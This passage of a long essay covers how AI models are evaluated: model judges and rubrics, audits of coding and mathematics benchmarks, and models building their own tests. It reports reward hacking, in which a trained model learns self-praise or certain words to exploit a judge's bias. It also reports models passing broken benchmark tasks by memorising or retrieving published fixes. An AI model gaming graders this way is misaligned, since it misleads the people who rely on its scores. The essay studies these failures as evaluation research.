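Agreement between model judges and experts can depend more on the choice of experts than on the choice of model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. If disagreement among experts limits these rates, better models won't raise them much.

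Judges can agree with each other without agreeing with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagree most and has a model rewrite those parts. When the task was grading summaries, the judges agreed more with each other after the rewrite, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. An evaluator who saw only the judges' marks would have thought the rubric had improved.

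### What judges reward besides quality

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers. One way to measure this is to compare results before and after a correction for length. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports both for AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a model judge compares answers with a reference model's. Adding new criteria during training raised the trained model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. With the correction, it rose from 28.0% to 31.5%, so the gain shrank from 8.6 points to 3.5. Some of the extra length may have been useful, in which case the correction removes too much.

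Judges may also favour their own work. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers. But the experts also agreed less with each other about capable models' work, because it was harder to tell from a professional's, so the grader's lower agreement doesn't show how large the preference is. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the judge's marks with experts' marks for several models. If a judge gave its own answers 8 points more than experts did, and other models' answers 3 points more, its preference for itself would be 5 points.

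Small biases matter more once a model trains on the judge's scores, because training reinforces whatever earns them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding known biases to a judge. An answer got a bonus of 0.5 if it had a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without the bonus, and then tested it on two benchmarks:

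| Training | Following instructions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without the added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge that rewards certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge that rewards self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the bonus for self-praise, the model ended up doing worse on both benchmarks than it had before training. Most natural biases are probably weaker than this bonus, so the damage in ordinary training may be smaller or take longer to appear.

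When trained on instructions, the model began to exploit the bonus for certain words after about 116 steps but took about 478 to exploit the one for self-praise. Early in training, answers with self-praise were less likely to be good, so the rest of the score discouraged them. A developer who stopped a trial run after 400 steps would have missed the self-praise problem. In two other settings, the model never began to exploit the bonus.

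### Training on rubric scores

Despite these risks, rubrics are attractive for training because they give partial credit. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, and partial credit makes such ties less likely. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that only about 6.5% of groups gave a useful signal with an all-or-nothing reward.

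#### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

Going by the majority of the three stronger judges, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria before training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, of the criteria GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, but the HealthBench score of the model being trained peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the stronger judges rejected only 15% to 21% of new credits, and the final HealthBench score was 0.316.

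The two training judges had differed by only four to six points of F1 when compared with experts, which greatly understated how differently they would perform in training.

The errors followed a few patterns. A judge might give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not the dose. It might credit something the answer only implied, or accept a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but both made every kind, in nearly the same proportions.

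#### When the rubric is incomplete

A model can also raise its score without fooling the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three stronger judges to compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

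The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. People can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead. The model's medical answers were 2.8 times as long as before training.

Models did all of this grading, so the results don't show that people would have preferred the untrained model. The judges grading without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. Other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

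Other training results are more favourable but modest. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics*, two judges that didn't see the rubric still preferred the rubric-trained versions, though scores rose by only about one point out of 100. *Autorubric* (2026) found the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about facts and content were still not met.

#### When people grade the results

Goel and colleagues tested their trained model with human experts. They trained Qwen3-30B to write plans for machine-learning research, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Afterwards, 25 experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal:

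| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The gain held up when experts graded the plans, but it was moderate, with the average overall rating rising from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also noticed that the plans covered more but were more complicated, the same kind of side effect that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' view of which would lead to better results is a prediction.

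Several choices probably helped. Plans grew much longer in early trials, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also avoided general faults such as vagueness, weak justification and excessive cost. In trials with a smaller model, removing either the specific criteria or the checks for general faults cut the share of criteria met from about 30% to about 20%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

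They also stopped early, using the model from step 100, because after about 120 steps the training judge's scores rose faster than Claude's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the change in the gap between the two judges' scores matters more than its size. A judge that always gives five points too many adds the same five points to the gap throughout training. If the gap grows, the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without a matching improvement in its work.

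A developer training the most capable model may have no stronger judge to compare with. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs none. At several points in training, they show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this difference stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

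### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can include only criteria that its writers could state. METR found that software tests miss qualities maintainers want, such as good documentation, and a model judge could check some of these if somebody wrote them down. A model judge can extend automated grading from what a program can check to what people can describe, but evaluators can't rely on it to determine whether they described the right things.

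In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The official rules fully specified how to mark ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those ten similar marks. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Most models gave marks close to the majority's, and none consistently gave the other examiner's marks. If developers chose a benchmark's judge by its agreement with these examiners, the benchmark would adopt the majority's reading, even though nothing in the official rules shows that this reading is right.

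Stating the criteria is often a large part of the work. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, higher than any trained version scored without it. The model could already meet most of the criteria once it was given them. Similarly, clients who commission a report sometimes can't say what they want until they see a draft.

Models can also help write grading criteria. Goel and colleagues had models extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, and experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. But those papers already described a way to reach the goal, and no such paper exists for a question that nobody has answered.

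### Learning from experts' choices

One reply is that people often recognise quality they can't define. An experienced lawyer may know which of two memos is better without being able to say why, and a model trained on many such choices might learn the standard behind them.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first part of this argument. For each of 30 legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, following different instructions. Practising lawyers then either scored answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better of two. The ranking from the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. Model judges showed the same pattern.

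The high correlation came from combining about 50 choices per task. A single choice was much less reliable, matching the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. The intended order is also only a stand-in for quality. If the better instructions mainly made the answers look more professional, choices based on a general impression would match the order even if the legal work were no better. However, a lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

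To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly assume that each answer has an unknown quality *q*, and that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(*q*_A − *q*_B), where σ is again the logistic function. If 73% of lawyers prefer A, A's quality is one unit higher than B's. A model can then learn to predict *q* from an answer's text and score answers that no lawyer has compared. GDPval's grader suggests that a model can come fairly close to professionals' choices without a list of criteria.

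However, a judge that learns from choices can still be wrong, and a model can exploit its errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training against a learned judge eventually lowered the scores given by a better judge. These errors are also harder to find than errors in a rubric, because nobody can read a learned standard. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by turning experts' comments on drafts into explicit criteria. The criteria made models better at predicting experts' comments, but they again cover only what the experts put into words.

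The result also depends on whose choices the judge learns from. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of emotional support from AI. Two clinically trained experts agreed on how soothing the replies were with a kappa of 0.80, but the average lay rating agreed with the experts' average at only 0.53. The figures were 0.69 and 0.51 for how well the replies helped a person see their situation differently. A judge trained on lay people's choices would therefore learn a somewhat different standard from one trained on experts' choices, and someone would still have to decide which to use.

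## Models as finders of faults in existing tests

A faulty task can cause a model to fail, or it can pass work that is wrong. Evaluators now use models to look for such faults in benchmarks that people already rely on. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI used both agents and engineers to audit SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which scores had risen very fast.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presented its benchmark as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Like its predecessor, it takes tasks from the history of real software projects and grades solutions with tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the share of the 731 public tasks that leading models passed rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

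OpenAI checked the tasks in three steps:

1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, read the project's files and study how models had failed. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement.
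3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the original solution before they looked at the filter's analysis.

The agents needed access to the files because instructions that look vague may be clear to anyone who reads the surrounding code.

The researcher working with agents judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Most of the faults were of four kinds:

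- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions don't mention, so they reject correct work.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.
- Misleading instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers agreed with 74% of the categories the agents had assigned. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The agents probably flagged fewer because a test that passes incomplete work produces no failure to investigate, so a reviewer has to think of what the test should have checked. Overly strict tests are easier to find because an agent can investigate why several models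 failed in the same way.

The total also depends on the filter, because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same review. If one in ten of those is also broken, the true count is about 44 higher. But the engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have made them quicker to find fault. METR addressed a similar problem by mixing human-written changes into the code its maintainers reviewed. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the filter missed faults and how often the engineers reported faults in sound tasks.

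### What the faults do to the trend

A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
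| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Smallest possible rise on the remaining tasks | 32% to 73% | 35% to 70% |

The real number of passes on broken tasks is probably higher, since no model is likely to pass every sound task. A model that passed 90% of the 482 sound tasks would have needed 153 passes on broken ones to reach 80.3%.

Low-coverage tests account for some of these passes, but not all. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 passes came from tasks with some other main fault. By the agents' count, at least 26 of the 56 did.

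A task can be unfair without being impossible. If a hidden test requires a function to have a particular name, a model may use that name by chance or because it remembers it from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the older benchmark whose tests, but not its instructions, required a setting called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the project in question, had added this setting around version 4.1. Models can also look answers up. Hyrax (2026) reports that the company Cursor found that in many successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the published fix, and that scores fell when Cursor prevented this. Finally, some passes may mean that the reviewers were wrong to call a task broken.

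Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, however. The starting score of 23.3% is about 170 passes. Even if all 170 were on sound tasks and the later model passed all 249 broken tasks, it would still have passed 338 sound ones, about twice as many as before. At least 168 of the 417 additional passes therefore came from tasks the engineers hadn't judged broken. Models may also have remembered or looked up some of those answers, which checking the tasks can't reveal.

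The faults matter most for comparisons between the best models. Any score above 66%, or 73% by the agents' count, must include passes on broken tasks, so a lead of a few points above that level may come from better guessing or memorization. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, it includes at least 126 to 175 passes on broken ones. The best score on Scale AI's own leaderboard, which uses a standard setup, was 61.5% in mid-September. A model could get that score without passing any broken tasks. The two lists cover different models, though, so the setup may not explain the whole difference.

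### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only in February 2026, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified had already been through a human check in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500.

For the February audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

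| Fault | Problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 49 |
| Tests check for functions the instructions don't mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

In one case, the original contributor had fixed three issues at once. The benchmark's instructions described only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the issue they had been told about and still failed.

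Models played a smaller part in this audit than in the one of SWE-Bench Pro. People chose which problems to review based on the models' failures, but engineers found the faults. OpenAI also used models to look for memorised answers. GPT-5 questioned three other models over up to 15 turns, adapting its approach, while a model judge rated how much they revealed about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identifier.

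Choosing problems by o3's failures is a good way to find strict tests but a poor way to find lenient ones, because o3 would usually have passed a lenient test and the engineers would never have seen the problem. The benchmark does contain some lenient tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that found inadequate tests in 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks.

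Here the faults probably made progress look slower than it was, which could have led a forecaster to see a slowdown in ability. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but with 82 faulty problems out of 500, a model that solved every other problem and made no lucky guesses would score only 83.6%. But memorization also raised scores, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and nobody has separated the two effects.

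### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, run by Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correcting. There were errors even though FrontierMath should be easier to check than software, since the model submits a definite answer and a program compares it with the key.

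That was a serious underestimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a thorough human review then led to a revised version in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

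Models helped find the faults, though Epoch AI's figures don't show how many they would have found on their own. The final share was higher than the share the AI-assisted review had flagged, possibly because people found faults the models had missed or because the final count included errors that weren't fatal.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports, from Epoch AI's posts, that correcting the problems raised scores and left the rankings much the same. We would expect scores to rise when wrong answer keys are corrected, because a model that solved the problem correctly got no credit before, and a model is very unlikely to match the key's wrong answer by chance. Rankings can stay much the same if all the models lost marks on the same problems.

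Faulty problems do more damage to forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems were beyond the models of the time. The researchers knew of errors in 2% of the problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. This means about 30% had seemed out of reach before they subtracted the 10%. But 42% of the problems had faults, so all of that 30% could have been faulty. Probably not all of them were, but the estimate had no real basis. A model capable of solving those problems would have seemed to have reached its limit.

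### How many faults models find

Researchers measure an automatic auditor's recall, the share of real faults that it reports, and its precision, the share of its reports that are real faults. If a benchmark has 100 faults, an auditor with 60% recall and 50% precision produces 120 reports, of which 60 are correct, and misses 40 faults.

Measuring recall requires a list of faults that other people have already found. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had corrected 24 separate faults in 17 of these tasks. The paper's auditor, BenchGuard, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and computer setup in a single prompt and asks where they contradict each other.

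Wang and colleagues built a more elaborate auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, in which an agent can open files and run commands. They tried it on the same tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6, counting only reports that identified the exact fault:

| Auditor | Known faults | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
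| BenchGuard | 24 in BIXBench | 54% | 39% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 24 in BIXBench | 63% | 50% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 67% | 58% |

The precision figures are too low, because a report counts as wrong if the fault isn't on the list of known faults, and these lists are incomplete. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues tested noticed this, but the experts hadn't marked it. Wang and colleagues checked 11 reports on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed, and eight were exactly right.

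To estimate precision better, the researchers reviewed 56 reports of major faults in 12 well-known benchmarks by hand. They judged 73% of the reports right and 91% at least partly right, though they may have been generous because they were checking their own team's auditor. When the auditor could also read records of models' attempts, 92% of 25 reports on SWE-bench Verified were right.

Using several models finds more faults but creates more work. With five models, BenchGuard matched 20 of the 24 BIXBench faults, while the best single model matched 13. The number of reports rose from 66 to 383, many of them duplicates. The audit cost less than $15, and Tu and colleagues needed under an hour to sort through the reports that didn't match a known fault. This was little extra work for them, but settling every dispute about the biology would take longer.

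BenchGuard also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution used another. In a second, the model had to give chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grading program checked for the drugs' names. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults. A model may be better placed to notice such mismatches because it has only the files, while the people who wrote the task already know what they meant.

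An auditor can still miss many faults in a benchmark that people have examined closely. Without records of models' attempts, Auto Benchmark Audit reported any kind of fault in only 57 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82 tasks, so the auditor missed at least 25 of those.

#### Where the faults are

Auto Benchmark Audit reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13%) and programming (14%), and much higher in professional work (38%) and medicine (42%). This fits the idea that fair tests are harder to write where success is harder to specify.

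But the auditor may also be less suited to such tasks. It considers a task fair if most of five experienced practitioners could produce something that passes, given only the instructions. By that standard, it reported major faults in 80 of 220 office tasks from GDPval. A vague request from a client might fail the same standard, though dealing with vague requests is part of the job.

Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks whose grading is inherently subjective, because their auditor has to compare each task with a fixed standard, such as an answer key or a test. Models can make existing tests more accurate, but this kind of audit doesn't help evaluators test work that has no stated standard.

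When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, average performance rose by nearly 10% and some models changed rank. Part of such a rise could be an artefact, because an auditor that can see where models failed may be more inclined to blame the task, and removing tasks that models fail always raises the average. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that agents' failures did not cause the additional fault reports.

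### Outside checks on OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's models compete on SWE-Bench Pro, and the 80.3% score belonged to a competitor. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* lists it as the result Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. The audit also relied on OpenAI's coding agent and recommended agents for this sort of work. Still, OpenAI had to withdraw advice it had given the field five months earlier, which is some evidence that it wasn't acting only in its own interest.

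Others had reached similar conclusions before July. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task was supposed to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked this. In another task, the tests came from a buggy version of the program, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would fail. A commenter who audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

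Auto Benchmark Audit, which ran on an Anthropic model, provides a further comparison:

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Share of tasks judged faulty |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, major faults only | 11.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, including minor faults | 31.1% |
| LessWrong commenter, unsolvable tasks | 15% to 24% |
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 34.1% |

The estimates differ partly because the auditors used different thresholds for calling a task broken. Wang and colleagues classed a fault as minor if a competent developer could overcome it with some effort, and OpenAI may have called some tasks with such faults broken. Even audits with similar totals could disagree about which tasks are faulty. The outside audits support the claim that the benchmark has many faults, but they don't settle whether the share of faulty tasks is nearer to 15% or 30%. If only the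 85 tasks with major faults were broken, the other 646 would be sound, and a model could score 80.3% without passing any broken tasks.

Datacurve ran the audit whose judge disagreed with about a third of SWE-Bench Pro's grades, and it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

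Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had promoted the benchmark as more realistic and resistant to contamination, meaning models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Scale AI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to OpenAI's audit. The LessWrong commenter had reported the faults in the benchmark's repository and received no reply.

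## Whether better models and better evaluations feed each other

Models now write tests, grade answers and find faults in benchmarks. If better models do this work better, and better tests help developers build better models, the shortage of tests could gradually solve itself. The argument has four steps, which form a loop:

1. Stronger models build more tests, and better ones.
2. The new tests reach work that nobody could measure before.
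3. Developers train on what the tests measure.
4. The resulting models are stronger at that work and build the next tests.

Better models and better evaluations could improve each other quickly and still leave most hard-to-specify work untested. If the new tests covered only the kinds of work that already have tests, models would keep improving at those, and forecasters would learn little about how well models do other work.

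### Evidence for each step

Models build many tests. One of the most detailed public accounts of this is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built six open models. Agents turned data-science competitions from the website Kaggle into training tasks. One agent read a competition's rules, held back some of the labelled data as hidden answers, and wrote the instructions and a grader. Another attempted the task, and two more repaired tasks and submissions that failed.

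Large developers say less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists writing evaluations as a research step, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* names evaluations among the main jobs of the company's agents. But OpenAI sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI categories that group evaluation runs with training runs, so the agents may run many more tests than they write.

It is less clear that tests improve as models do. In AutoDataBench and EVALBUILDER, agents mostly wrote tasks of the wrong difficulty or tests that ranked models poorly, and neither study compared successive models from one developer. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a model writes a task in a single pass, models of similar ability can often solve it despite its convoluted wording.

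The evidence that developers train on what they measure is much stronger. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training against automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant method for the later stages of training. A job advertisement from OpenAI describes one team that builds training environments and graders and has also produced evaluations such as GDPval, SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench. The K2 team modelled its Kaggle tasks on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, then evaluated the trained models on MLE-bench. Any improvement on MLE-bench may therefore come partly from practice with that kind of task.

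Training on model-built tasks doesn't always make a model much stronger, though. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training a model with reinforcement learning on 1,516 generated environments. The model's pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps and then stopped rising, and the gains were not statistically significant. The training reward kept going up, so the model was still improving on its training environments but not on anything else the researchers measured.

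There is better evidence that models speed up the development of their successors. METR, which Anthropic gave extensive access to internal data, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. These findings don't show how much of the acceleration came from better tests, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

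The weakest step is the claim that new tests cover previously unmeasured work. The benchmarks that extended measurement furthest, such as GDPval for office tasks and the Remote Labor Index for freelance projects, relied on people to supply the work and judge the results. Models have mostly added tests of a familiar kind. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), for example, uses models to clone real websites so that agents can practise on them safely. The method deliberately limits the new tasks to those a program can check.

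### How far the loop could go

A made-up example shows why this step matters so much. Suppose tests cover 20% of valuable work, and each generation of models helps cover a quarter of what remains. Coverage rises to 40%, then 55%, then 66%. If only 60% of valuable work can be specified, and each generation helps cover a quarter of what remains of that, coverage rises to 30%, then 38%, then 43%.

In general, coverage after *n* generations is

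*L* − (*L* − *c*)(1 − *r*)^*n*

where *L* is the ceiling, *c* is the initial coverage and *r* is the share of the remaining gap that each generation closes. The table adds two variations:

| Assumptions | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, a quarter of the gap each time | 40% | 55% | 66% | 100% |
| Ceiling of 60%, a quarter of the gap each time | 30% | 38% | 43% | 60% |
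| Ceiling of 60%, half of the gap each time | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| No ceiling, but a fifth of existing coverage is lost to saturation each time | 36% | 45% | 50% | 56% |

If coverage has a ceiling of 60%, it reaches only 55% after three generations even at double the speed, which is less than the 66% it reaches at the slower speed without a ceiling. Saturation can have much the same effect as a ceiling, because some new tests only replace old ones.

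In all these cases, each generation adds less coverage than the one before. If better models were also better at building tests, *r* would rise. If *r* were 25%, 40% and 55% in three successive generations, coverage would reach 84% without a ceiling but only 52% with a ceiling of 60%.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and it isn't obvious how to count "valuable work". Still, the illustration shows that we can't tell how much of that work tests will eventually cover from evidence about how fast tests are built. Developers publish that kind of evidence most readily.

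### The case that measurement widens

When tasks are cheap to build, it becomes worth testing things that evaluators would otherwise skip. TASTE produced customer-service tasks for a few dollars each, while each FrontierCode task took maintainers at least a working week. The tasks are very different, so these figures don't show how much would be saved on the same task. But at a few dollars per task, evaluators can afford a test for a small profession or a single company's workflow.

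Models can also make it possible for a program to check some work that used to need an expert grader. Theory papers about machine learning often prove bounds, for example on how fast an error shrinks as data grows, without specifying the constants, so a program can't check an answer by comparing it with a fixed key. The agents in *K2-Horizon* split a paper's proof into smaller problems and write a checker for each one. The checker ignores the constant but requires the right dependence on every other quantity. Another agent rewrites the main question so that the key step of the argument leads to a result that a program can check. The test doesn't assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

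The same team had agents turn technical documents into simulators, where a model might, for example, test a chemical process before changing its settings. A simulator can reward a sensible sequence of experiments, which a question with a fixed answer can't easily do. The team kept a simulated task only if a strategy using the information available to the solver beat both random actions and doing nothing.

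Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) provides better evidence on hard-to-specify work. Anthropic looked for moments when its researchers had taken what turned out to be a detour. It gave Claude models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better in 51% of 129 cases, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

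This is a test of research judgement, for which Newman knew of no benchmark, and people would have taken far longer to grade it. It doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The 13-point rise is more informative, but with 129 cases its standard error is about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent. The judge may also have preferred answers from newer Claude models for reasons unrelated to quality.

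Anthropic says that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding work, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude model also judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. If the figures are right, models are improving even at work without a clear specification. But the figures cover only capabilities Anthropic could measure, so they aren't evidence that unmeasured ones are improving as fast.

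### The case that the skew deepens

Models most easily write tests like the ones they trained on, which have a definite answer and a program to check it. Training on those tests then makes models better at the same kind of work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. The pattern has exceptions, since the same post describes experiments in the life sciences, where checking takes longer.

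Training on generated tests can even make models worse at skills those tests leave out. In *LegoEnv*, every request required the model to change something, so nothing rewarded it for declining. After supervised training, two of the weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of recognising when none of their tools fit a request. The researchers noticed the drop only because a separate benchmark already measured this skill. Otherwise, the loop would have seemed to be making progress.

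A model may also share blind spots with the models it tests. GPT-6.1 Sol apparently got credit for matching some of the mistakes in an answer key it had written. In the theory tasks from *K2-Horizon*, a reference solution has to pass every checker, but Kimi K3 played all the agent roles, so a solution and its checker could agree because it misunderstood the problem the same way when writing both. The team guards against this by comparing the answers with the theorem in the original paper, which is possible only when the right answer has already been published.

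Finally, a model can't determine what people want just by getting better at raising a score. In another experiment described by Anthropic, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Using the weaker model as supervisor instead of correct answers lowers the stronger model's performance, and the score was the share of that loss recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and they still had to decide whether the score measured the right thing. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

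OpenAI reports a similar division of labour, in which people set research priorities and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share is weak evidence about ability, since a good plan may take only a page. But over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so people were also steering work they had already defined.
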